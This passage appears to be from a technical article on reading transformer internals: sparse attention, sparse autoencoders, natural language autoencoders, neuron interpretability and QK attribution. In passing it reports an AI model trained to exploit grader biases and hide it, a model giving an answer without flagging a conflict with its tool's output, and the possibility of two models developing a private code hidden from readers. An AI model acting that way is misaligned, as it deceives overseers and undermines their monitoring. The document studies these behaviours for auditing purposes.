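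GPT-2 then used only 0.22% of its attention connections, and OLMo-7B used 0.44%. The GPT-2 experiments used texts of 64 tokens, which give a left-to-right head 2,080 possible connections, so an average head used fewer than ten. OLMo-7B largely kept its scores on standard benchmarks. In GPT-2, attention to the start of the text almost vanished from the sixth layer on, as we would expect if attention sinks exist because softmax makes each head put its attention somewhere.

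Draye and colleagues then looked for circuits, the sets of components that a model uses for particular tasks. They ranked the components by how much each affected the model's preference for the right answer, and counted how many they needed to account for 90% of that preference. For copying a sequence of letters, they needed 61 heads in ordinary GPT-2 and 9 in the sparse version. In most of those nine, each token attended to one earlier position at a fixed distance, as expected. Across all tasks and both models, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

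A small model trained from scratch to add two-digit numbers shows what readable attention could look like. In its first layer, each digit of the answer attends to the two digits it depends on. In the second layer, it attends to the carried digit only when there is one. An ordinary model solved the same problems with attention spread over nearly all positions.

However, the sparse model works differently from the original. In GPT-2, only 40% to 50% of the most important heads were the same before and after the extra training. Individual connections overlapped by 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. A heat map of the sparse model therefore can't simply be used to explain the original's answers, but a developer could deploy the sparse model and explain its answers instead.

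### Small circuits and influential words

These results look more encouraging than those of Meister and colleagues, but the experiments changed different parts of the model and measured different things. Meister and colleagues made one attention layer sparse and left the encoder beneath it free to mix words. Their recurrent encoder mixes words without attention, so no change to the attention weights could have prevented it. Draye and colleagues restricted attention in every layer of a transformer, where information can move between positions only through attention. They measured how many components a task needs, but didn't test whether a word with a high weight is influential.

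*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of interpretability research, states that attention-sparse training "makes attention patterns interpretable". That is fair if "interpretable" means simpler and easier to trace, but it is less clear that the patterns show which words a state's information came from. GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads, so even with only 0.22% of attention connections remaining, an average position has roughly 10 to 20 incoming connections. Each brings information from a state that may already contain information from other positions, so a state in a late layer could still mix information from many words.

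One direct test, which nobody seems to have run yet, would be to train three versions of the same transformer on film reviews: one with ordinary attention, one with gates in the last layer only, and one with gates in every layer. Researchers could then compare the models at equal accuracy, measuring how many words influence each state and how well the attention weights predict the effect of deleting words. If mixing is the main obstacle, gates in the last layer alone should help little, while gates in every layer should make each weight correspond more closely to the word at its position.

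### Sparse parameters

Sparse attention limits where information comes from, but doesn't make the information easier to describe. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to simplify the whole computation. The "weights" in their title are the model's learned parameters, not its attention weights. After every training step, they kept only the largest parameters in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one parameter in a thousand was nonzero.

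They trained small models on Python code and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. At the same prediction loss, circuits in sparse models had about 16 times fewer connections than circuits in ordinary ones. They also worked out in detail how some of the circuits operate, and three of these show how differently attention can behave even in a model that people can read:

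- **Closing a string.** The model has to end a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early feedforward network marks the opening quote and records whether it is single or double. A later head uses the mark as its key and the kind of quote as its value. A heat map would correctly highlight the opening quote, and we also know what the head takes from it.
- **Counting brackets.** To work out how deeply a list is nested, one head attends almost equally to every position and averages a signal that is active only at opening brackets. A heat map would be nearly blank, although the head's job is clear from its values.
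- **Remembering a variable's type.** After "current = set()", one head copies the name "current" into the state at "set()". When the name appears again later, another head finds "set()" by matching that copied name. The heat map would highlight the right place, but the match depends on a word from a different position.

The last circuit works only if states mix information from different words, so forcing every state to represent only its own word would have broken it. The head in the bracket circuit takes an average, which led to the prediction that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model misjudge the nesting. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

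Small circuits can still mislead. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduced most of the size advantage but found that the circuits sometimes worked differently from the full model. In one task, the model had to choose "he" or "she" to match a name, and one of its heads attended strongly to the name. The extracted circuit had no queries or keys in that head, so its attention was uniform, and it got the right answer from values that were active only on names. The search also found a circuit of about 30 components that was over 95% accurate on a nonsense version of the task, with "is" and "when" as the answers. Drori removed components by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with their averages, which may give more faithful circuits. Drori blames the extraction method and draws no conclusion about sparse training.

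In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual feedforward parameters rather than circuits. They set one parameter at a time to zero, had a language model write a rule for where this changed the predictions, and tested the rule on new text. They found reliable rules for 15% and 9.6% of the non-zero parameters in two sparse models, against 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. Most of the non-zero parameters in the sparse models still had no reliable rule, and the test didn't cover attention.

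Removing parameters from a finished model doesn't seem to bring the same benefit. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the parameters of a vision transformer and retrained it to recover accuracy. The circuits for recognising particular classes had slightly more components than before. Vision models may differ from language models, and Zhang's models were less sparse than Gao and colleagues', but the result suggests that sparsity has to shape how the model learns its computation.

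The main barrier to using weight-sparse models in practice is the computation they need, which Gao and colleagues estimate is 100 to 1,000 times more than for ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters, and they don't expect such models to reach the frontier. Adding sparse attention takes much less computation. Draye and colleagues trained each of their two main models on a single graphics processor in one or two weeks. However, the contents of the states still have to be interpreted by other means.

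## How readable are a model's internal states today?

In 2021, when Meister and colleagues asked what attention weights can show if internal states are uninterpretable, researchers had few ways to describe what a state contained. They now have several: rewriting the state as a short list of recognisable properties, having a language model describe it in English, or examining the individual neurons that contributed to it. All of these work some of the time, but researchers disagree about how much of a state they capture and which units to examine.

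### Why single neurons looked unreadable

A neuron is one unit of a feedforward network. It computes a single number, its activation, from the state, then multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the residual stream. If every neuron stood for one concept, we could find out what a layer had added by listing its active neurons.

Many neurons, however, seemed to be polysemantic, meaning they do several unrelated jobs. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. In a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of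 neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

The leading explanation was superposition. On this hypothesis, a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction, with the directions as close to right angles as the space allows. Suppose that a layer has two neurons and has to represent three properties of a text. It could use (1, 0) for French, (−0.5, 0.87) for computer code and (−0.5, −0.87) for sport. To check for a property, a later layer takes the dot product of the state with that property's direction:

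| Text | State | French | Code | Sport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Code | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| French and code | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

When a text has only one of the three properties, the later layer can recover that property exactly by setting negative results to zero. When a text has two, the layer recovers each at half strength. The scheme works well if properties rarely occur together, but neither neuron corresponds to a single property, and the first changes with all three.

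*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is only one explanation of it. If a two-neuron layer represented just two properties, in the directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7), it would have enough room for both, yet each neuron would still respond to both. So a network can have polysemantic neurons without being short of space.

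### Sparse autoencoders

If the meaningful units are directions rather than neurons, researchers have to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns them from a large collection of states. It rewrites a state h as a weighted sum:

h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m + b + error

Each d is the direction of one learned feature, each f is that feature's strength in this state, and b is a constant vector. There are usually many more features than numbers in the state, but only a few have a strength above zero at any one time. In the standard version, the autoencoder computes the strengths from the state with learned vectors e and constants c, and training minimises the error plus a penalty on the total strength:

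fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · h + cᵢ)

loss = ‖error‖² + λ(f₁ + … + f_m)

A larger λ gives shorter lists of features and larger errors. After training, researchers name each feature by looking at the texts in which it is strongest. In 2023, Anthropic used this method to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, and in 2024 it applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models.

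Suppose the two-neuron layer is in the state (1, 0.2), and the autoencoder gives French a strength of 0.9 and everything else 0. The rebuilt state is (0.9, 0), so the error is (0.1, 0.2), or about 5% of the state measured by squared length. The error is small by this measure, but the label "French" doesn't show whether the model needed the missing part.

Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much worse a language model predicts text when the states in one layer are replaced with versions rebuilt by an autoencoder. With the best autoencoders of the time, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. The conversion into computation is rough and the estimate is two years old, but it shows why a rise in prediction error that looks modest can mean a large loss of ability.

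Sparse autoencoders can also describe a state only as a sum of features from a fixed list. That list can have unpredictable gaps, and someone still has to work out what each feature means.

### Natural language autoencoders

A newer method replaces the fixed list with ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models together at Anthropic. One turns a state into a description, and the other has to rebuild the state from the description alone:

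1. The researchers take a state from a middle or late layer of the model they want to study.
2. The verbaliser, which starts as a copy of that model, receives the state in place of one token's embedding in a fixed prompt and writes a few short paragraphs.
3. The reconstructor, a copy of the model's layers up to the same depth, reads the paragraphs and produces a vector ĥ.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer to h. It also makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that led to good reconstructions, which is a form of reinforcement learning.

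The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average state. The FVE is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average and 1 if it rebuilds every state perfectly. The researchers first trained both models on summaries of the text leading up to each state, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. After the main training, the autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8, so 20% to 40% of the variation in the states is still missing from the descriptions.

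Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions became more informative, using five kinds of task where they knew what the states should contain. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. For example, accuracy on a classification task rose from 83% to 86% for Claude Opus 4.6. The Opus autoencoder had the lowest FVE of the three but did best on four of the five tasks. The models differ in other ways too, but FVE alone doesn't measure how useful a description is.

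One experiment tested whether a description matched something the model used. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the model's state at the end of that line, before it had written any of the next, already mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, rebuilt a state from each version, and added the difference to the model's real state. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme and most often ended on "mouse" or "house". The method worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. The result is still better evidence than a plausible description alone, because editing the description changed the output in the predicted way.

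Another case shows what such descriptions could add to an attention map. Researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem to solve with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 while reading the question and drew on that stored answer later. A separate analysis with learned features supported this, and found that the model attended more strongly to the stored answer than to the tool's result. An attention map might have highlighted the words of the question, but it would not have shown that the states there already held the answer.

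### Can a fluent description be wrong?

Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions from which the reconstructor can rebuild the state. It doesn't directly reward truth or readable English. The two models could in principle develop a private code, in which word choice or the order of points carries information that a human reader would miss. In early runs without the preparatory summaries, the text sometimes turned into gibberish while the FVE kept rising.

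Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code in the finished autoencoders by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only a little, so most of the information seems to be in the text's ordinary meaning.

A bigger problem is that the descriptions often make false claims about the text the model has just read. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims about the general topic were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Removing a true claim from a description tended to damage the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the effect was too noisy to use for checking individual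 claims.

These checks cover only claims about the input, which anyone can compare with the text. A claim that the model "suspects a test" can't be checked this way, so the researchers changed the conditions and watched whether the descriptions changed as expected. Descriptions mentioned being tested more often in safety and ability tests than in real use, and generally less often when the test prompts looked more realistic. This supports comparisons between conditions, but a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model assigns a 20% chance to being in a test.

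The verbaliser may also supply information of its own. One experiment used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit the known biases of automated graders, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents that could read the verbaliser's descriptions found the cause of this behaviour without access to the model's training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help the agents, because the autoencoders had features for individual biases but none for the idea of grader bias.

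That is a strong result for auditing, but the verbaliser began as a copy of the manipulated model, so it had learned about the biases too. If its description of a state mentions them, the information could have come from the state or from the verbaliser's own parameters. The source may not matter to an auditor, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what an attention head could have read at that position. The results also depended on the layer. Autoencoders trained on a later layer of the same model mentioned specific biases, but not the graders.

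### The case for reading neurons directly

Other researchers argued that a model's original units had been readable all along, without translation. In an essay that the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026, Cammarata claims that the field misread its most famous examples. In the image model behind the early work on superposition, a car feature seemed to spread into dog neurons, apparently to save space. Cammarata, who helped find that circuit, now says that no later part of the network reads the combination back out. Retraining the model with newer improvements to its architecture, at the same size and on the same data, made 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret.

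For language models, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job and another 7% had two related jobs. In many apparent mixtures, the inputs shared a history. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. A researcher who saw only the finished neuron might think its inputs were unrelated. Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation one includes and what one counts as a single job.

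*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feedforward networks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in those networks to zero raised the prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron tested. Using the description, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

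Research outside Goodfire provides similar evidence. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that feedforward neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, and used those neurons to trace circuits.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 23 November 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the residual stream rather than what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both a question about a password-cracking tool and a question about the author of the fourth Gospel, so it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs. But the answers are "John the Ripper" and "John", and in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name.

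Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also report that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which they tested by moving outputs from one layer to another. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

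Neurons seem useful in practice, though they are not always the best tool. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Do readable neurons make a readable model?

The most detailed reply to Goodfire came from inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which took the 2.9% rise in error as a fixed limit and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within it. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number in use for each token still rose:

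| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Even if each of those 286,000 neurons had a perfect one-line description, nobody could read all the descriptions to understand one token. Single neurons may therefore be readable even though people can't follow all of them together. But the work on circuits suggests that explaining one decision may take far fewer neurons than preserving all of a model's predictions.

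The same study questions whether the 7.8% of neurons that Tigges and colleagues kept is typical. Their count left out a network that every token passes through. When that network was included, their rule kept about 18% of the active neurons, or 12% if all the neurons were ranked together. The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends mostly similar tokens to one small network, the neurons there will fire on similar tokens whatever they compute. In two other mixture-of-experts models, grouping tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the router made the neurons look almost as selective. Nobody has run this check on Goodfire's model, where the router depends less on which token it receives.

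The choice of test texts is another weak point. In reply to Goodfire, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposes trying the descriptions on gibberish, on attempts to trick the model into misbehaving, and on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. We most need an explanation in these cases, because we can predict little about what the model will do from reading the prompt.

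There are also doubts about the Jacobian lens, the tool Shone and Dunlap used to read neuron outputs. It estimates how a small change to the state in one layer affects later computation, averages this over many positions, and converts the result into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noisy positions corrupt the average, and they developed a version that mostly discards them. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the lens appeared to win a comparison in 7 of 11 layers, but its top words across all the prompts were the same nine generic filler words. This is a reason for caution about the lens, but it doesn't refute Shone and Dunlap's results, because GPT-2 is small and old and they also checked their hypotheses by switching neurons off.

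Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a unit to have a single meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five tests that researchers use to decide this, and notes that a unit can pass one and fail another. The "John" neuron seems to be an example, because it plays one causal role but doesn't fire on a coherent set of inputs. The best unit to study may also depend on the network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, the main directions of variation across many neurons gave more complete and more understandable explanations than single neurons did.

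Even if we could interpret a model's neurons, the states its attention heads use could still be hard to interpret. We would know what many of the components of a state are, but a head receives only their sum.

### Convincing explanations of random networks

A readable result can appear even when the network has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it didn't correct for the large number of comparisons.

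Méloux and colleagues did something similar with a version of BERT whose parameters were random. They ran 300 film-review sentences through it and looked for signs of sentiment in its states. Several patterns correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the states predicted sentiment with some success, even though this BERT had learned nothing. Different words still produce different states in a random network, so a classifier can learn which states go with words like "awful".

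A standard statistical correction removes the correlations in this example. Results that look strong compared with chance, but not compared with a random network, are harder to deal with. Méloux and colleagues cite studies in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in random transformers, and others in which heat maps stayed plausible after researchers randomised a model's parameters. Causal methods can fail too, because a large network may have several routes to the same answer, each supporting a different explanation.

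They recommend also running every method on a copy of the network with random weights, and counting only what the method finds in the trained network beyond that. For classifiers trained on states, this removed some false findings and made many others much weaker. The test is awkward for natural language autoencoders, since the verbaliser starts as a copy of the model under study and a random model can't write English. The rhyme experiment guards against false findings in a different way, by testing a prediction about the model's behaviour that could have failed.

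### What can people rely on these tools for?

Anthropic's plans reflect both the progress and the limits of interpretability. In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding a model's mechanisms, which had proved difficult. It now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

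One reason for the change is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading what a model writes. Translating internal states into text has been more successful than mapping whole mechanisms, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such translation tools in production. Lindsey adds that the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A description that shows nothing wrong doesn't establish that a model is safe, but descriptions can point investigators to the possible cause of a problem. When Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, for example, they led researchers to faulty training data.

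The internal states of current models are therefore partly interpretable. Someone who sees a dark cell on an attention map can now often identify the general topic of the state at the attended position, and sometimes a specific plan or a stored answer. The description will omit a sizeable part of the state and may include invented details, and researchers haven't agreed on the units for describing it. Even a complete description wouldn't show which part of the state the attention head matched and which part it copied.

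## What does attention show once states are split into learned features?

Splitting the states at both ends of an attention weight into learned features lets researchers study separately what the head matched and what it passed on. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method for doing this. The method's main tool, QK attribution, breaks an attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the query and one at the key.

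### From one score to many feature pairs

The query and the key are each a state multiplied by a learned matrix, so we can merge the two matrices, along with the division by the square root of the key's length, into a single matrix W. For a state h at the query position and a state k at the key position:

score = h · Wk

This formula is bilinear, which means that if we hold one state fixed, the contributions from the parts of the other simply add up. Now write each state as a sparse autoencoder does, with feature strengths f at the query and g at the key:

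h = f₁d₁ + … + f_m d_m + b + error

k = g₁d₁ + … + g_m d_m + b + error

Multiplying out gives:

score = sum over all pairs (i, j) of fᵢ gⱼ (dᵢ · Wdⱼ) + terms with a constant + terms with an error

Each feature pair contributes the product of three numbers: one feature's strength at the query, the other's strength at the key, and how well this head matches their directions. If each side has 50 active features plus a constant and an error term, there are 52 × 52 = 2,704 terms. Researchers sort them by size and read the largest.

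Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that first mentions visits to "Aunt Mary Sue" and then breaks off in the next sentence after "Aunt Mary". The model continues with "Sue". The numbers below are invented, but the pattern follows what they found in heads that attend from the second "Mary" to "Sue":

| At the query ("Mary") | Key: "token after 'Mary'" | Key: "name of an aunt or uncle" | Key: constant and error |
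|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 3.0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" | 0 | 1.6 | −0.1 |
| Constant and error | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The terms add up to a score of 5.5. The head attends to "Sue" both because the word follows an earlier "Mary" and because it is part of an aunt's name. A heat map would show one dark cell for both reasons.

The constants can matter too. In these heads, the constant at the query matched general name features at the key, so the heads tend to attend to names whatever the query contains. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) isolates this tendency by splitting every query and key into an average part and a part specific to its position. The average query shows which tokens a head favours regardless of where it attends from. In the paper's example text, one pair of features interacted much more strongly than any other. This is encouraging because 2,704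 terms of similar size would explain very little.

### What the head carries

QK attribution explains where a head attends, but a head can attend to a position and carry little information from it. Kamath and colleagues therefore add a second measure, the head loading, to attribution graphs. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) introduced these graphs, in which each node is an active feature and each edge shows how much one feature contributed to a later one. The original graphs held the attention weights fixed and added up the effects of all heads, so an edge between two positions didn't show which head carried the information or why it attended there.

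A head loading is one head's share of such an edge:

loading = a_s × a_t × (t · OVs) × attention weight

Here s and t are the directions of the source and target features, a_s and a_t are their strengths, and V and O are the head's value and output matrices. The bracket measures how far the head turns the source feature into the target feature. If the bracket is near zero, so is the loading, even when the attention weight is 0.9. A heat map shows only the attention weight, which is one of the four factors.

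Kamath and colleagues extract features after every layer so that each edge crosses only one attention block. Otherwise, the number of possible routes through the heads would grow exponentially with the number of layers. But the edges through feedforward networks are then no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt under study.

### Why "Aunt" leads to "Sally"

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original attribution graph had a strong edge from "Sally" in the first sentence to the output "Sally". This edge explains little, because it shows only that the model produced "Sally" by attending to the earlier "Sally".

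The head loadings pointed to a small set of heads, and QK attribution showed that these combine two rules, one for attending to any name and one for attending especially to names of aunts and uncles. The state at "Sally" contains a feature for such names because earlier heads attended from "Sally" back to "Aunt". In those earlier heads, a "first name" feature at the query matched a "title before a name" feature at the key, which is also active on words like "Mr.". So a heat map of the later heads correctly shades "Sally", but their attention to it depends partly on information from "Aunt".

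Kamath and colleagues tested this by turning down the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally", but only where the chosen heads compute their attention scores, so the heads could still have carried "Sally" if they had attended to it. The model stopped repeating the name and instead predicted generic names for aunts, which is strong evidence that the feature directs attention in this prompt. The researchers had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, apparently because later heads start attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed fewer than half as many interventions.

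The same kind of copying can depend on sound. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for examining attention heads across many texts, and describes a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The top feature pair matches an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break. A heat map would shade the line break but would not show the rhyme.

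### Correct answers and yellow bananas

To study how a model selects an option in a multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when World War II ended, with (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865 as the options. The heads that carry "B" to the answer respond to a "correct answer" feature on the key side. The constant term on the query side already makes these heads favor correct answers, and features for answering a multiple-choice question strengthen that preference.

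The researchers turned this feature down at option B, and in two further tests also added it at A or C. They report that the model's answer changed and take this as confirmation of the mechanism. They couldn't explain how the model recognises 1945 as correct. The graph suggests that features for 1945 combine with features for the end of the war, but error terms hide the step that combines them.

A yes-or-no question gave a less expected result. Asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, the model answers "Yes", and with "red" in place of "yellow" it answers "No". We might expect it to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the stated colour, but Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence of that. Instead, they found two groups of heads that compare the words directly:

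| Feature pair (query and key) | Effect on the score in concordance heads | Effect on the score in discordance heads |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow and banana | Raises it | Lowers it |
| Red and banana | Lowers it | Raises it |

When a concordance head attends to "banana", it writes a feature for plausible properties, which leads to the answer "Yes". When a discordance head attends to the same word, it writes a feature for discordant statements, which leads to "No". The same dark cell in an attention heat map can therefore support opposite answers, depending on which head it belongs to, and a map averaged over heads could look much the same for both questions.

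In the prompt with "yellow", the researchers turned down a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one at the query of these heads. Attention to "banana" fell in the concordance heads and rose in the discordance heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of one of these heads could also change the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" took a stronger intervention, perhaps because several things have to fit before a statement counts as correct.

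The same heads appear to check sums. For "18+5=23", a feature for numbers five apart matched the "5". The matching matrices give similar evidence without any learned features. Their eigenvalues are mostly positive in concordance heads, so similar states tend to raise the score there, and mostly negative in discordance heads, where similar states tend to lower it. This makes the result less likely to be an artifact of how the autoencoder split the states. It is still unclear how many kinds of property these heads can check.

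### From "Ivory" to "a"

The clearest example of a misleading heat map comes from another head in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Luger and colleagues noticed that it mostly attends between places and people. In one text, however, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to "a" in "we've had a real laugh" with a weight of 0.87, though nothing about the two words explains the connection.

They first tried to work out what the head does by testing it on sentences they wrote. From "Madrid", it attended to Messi rather than to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid. From "Europe", it attended to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe. They then generated 185 sentences that listed five cities as "all cities in" some country, with one city from elsewhere. In 98% of cases, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities.

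The head's queries and keys showed the same preference. In the model's states, a country and its own cities point in slightly similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.17. After the head turns the states into queries and keys, the average cosine is −0.47, compared with 0.01 for a country and cities in other countries. The head reverses the similarity, so a country's own cities get lower scores. Luger and colleagues call this "same-set suppression".

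QK attribution then connected the pattern to "Ivory", where an Ivory Coast feature paired with a Zambian feature at "a" made the largest contribution to the score. The text was about a trip to Zambia and had earlier mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian nonprofit. Luger and colleagues searched for heads that attended from "a" to "Chikumbuso" and found one in an earlier layer that wrote the Zambian features into the state at "a", where the later head matched them.

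To test the explanation, they replaced "Ivory Coast" with other names and measured the attention to "a":

| Name in the text | Attention weight on "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| 51 other African countries | 0.27 (median) |

Same-set suppression predicts the drop for Zambia and Lusaka. But most other countries also got far less attention than Ivory Coast, so a mismatch of countries can't account for the whole 0.87. Luger and colleagues say only that the Zambian feature partly explains the attention. It is also unclear why the head attended to "a" rather than to "Chikumbuso" itself.

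Even a partial explanation is much better than none. With only the heat map, a reader would have to treat the cell as noise or invent a reason for the word "a". With readable states, the researchers could see that the cell reflected a comparison between two countries, and they could trace one of those countries back to the word that introduced it.

They don't generalise from this because some of the texts in which the head is most active aren't about places, and others contain only places from one region. Same-set suppression seems to be only part of what the head does.

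### The answer-selection head

Luger and colleagues returned to one of the heads from the multiple-choice example and found that none of the texts in which it was most active contained a multiple-choice question. The head also helped classify sentiment and track two speakers in a dialogue. In each case, a key feature marked some content as relevant, a query feature indicated that the model was about to produce matching content, and the head copied the marked content.

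Different features were active in each kind of text, so the head could be doing one general job or several similar ones. To find out, the researchers passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and looked for other features that ended up close to it. Features that were almost at right angles to one another in the states came out close together, and most of the nearest ones also marked relevant content in some way. This suggests that the head treats many kinds of relevance as the same thing.

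The researchers' best guess is that the head has one job, but they aren't convinced. They have looked at only a handful of examples, and "finds the relevant content" is too vague to test because almost anything a head attends to could count as relevant. A testable description would have to predict which texts the head should ignore.

### Scores don't determine weights

QK attribution explains a score, but the attention weight depends on the scores at every other position too. Suppose that we remove the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the key in the "Mary Sue" example. The score falls by 2.0, from 5.5 to 3.5. With only one other position available, the effect on the weight depends entirely on that position's score:

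| Score at the other position | Weight on "Sue" before | Weight on "Sue" after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0.996 | 0.97 |

The same feature pair can therefore determine where the head attends or make almost no difference. Kamath and colleagues can list the terms at every position, including negative ones, but they have no automatic way to find the terms that determine which positions get the attention. Luger and colleagues suspect that heads may use the competition between positions to set priorities, for instance to attend to one kind of word if it is present and to another kind otherwise. Researchers can't detect such a rule by studying one pair of positions at a time.

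*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) explains the attention weight itself. Its method, ACC++, takes the directions that a head's own query and key matrices match most strongly and works out what each earlier component wrote in those directions, without using an autoencoder. It then removes these contributions, starting with those that affect the weight most, until the weight falls below a threshold, and counts the removed contributions as the cause.

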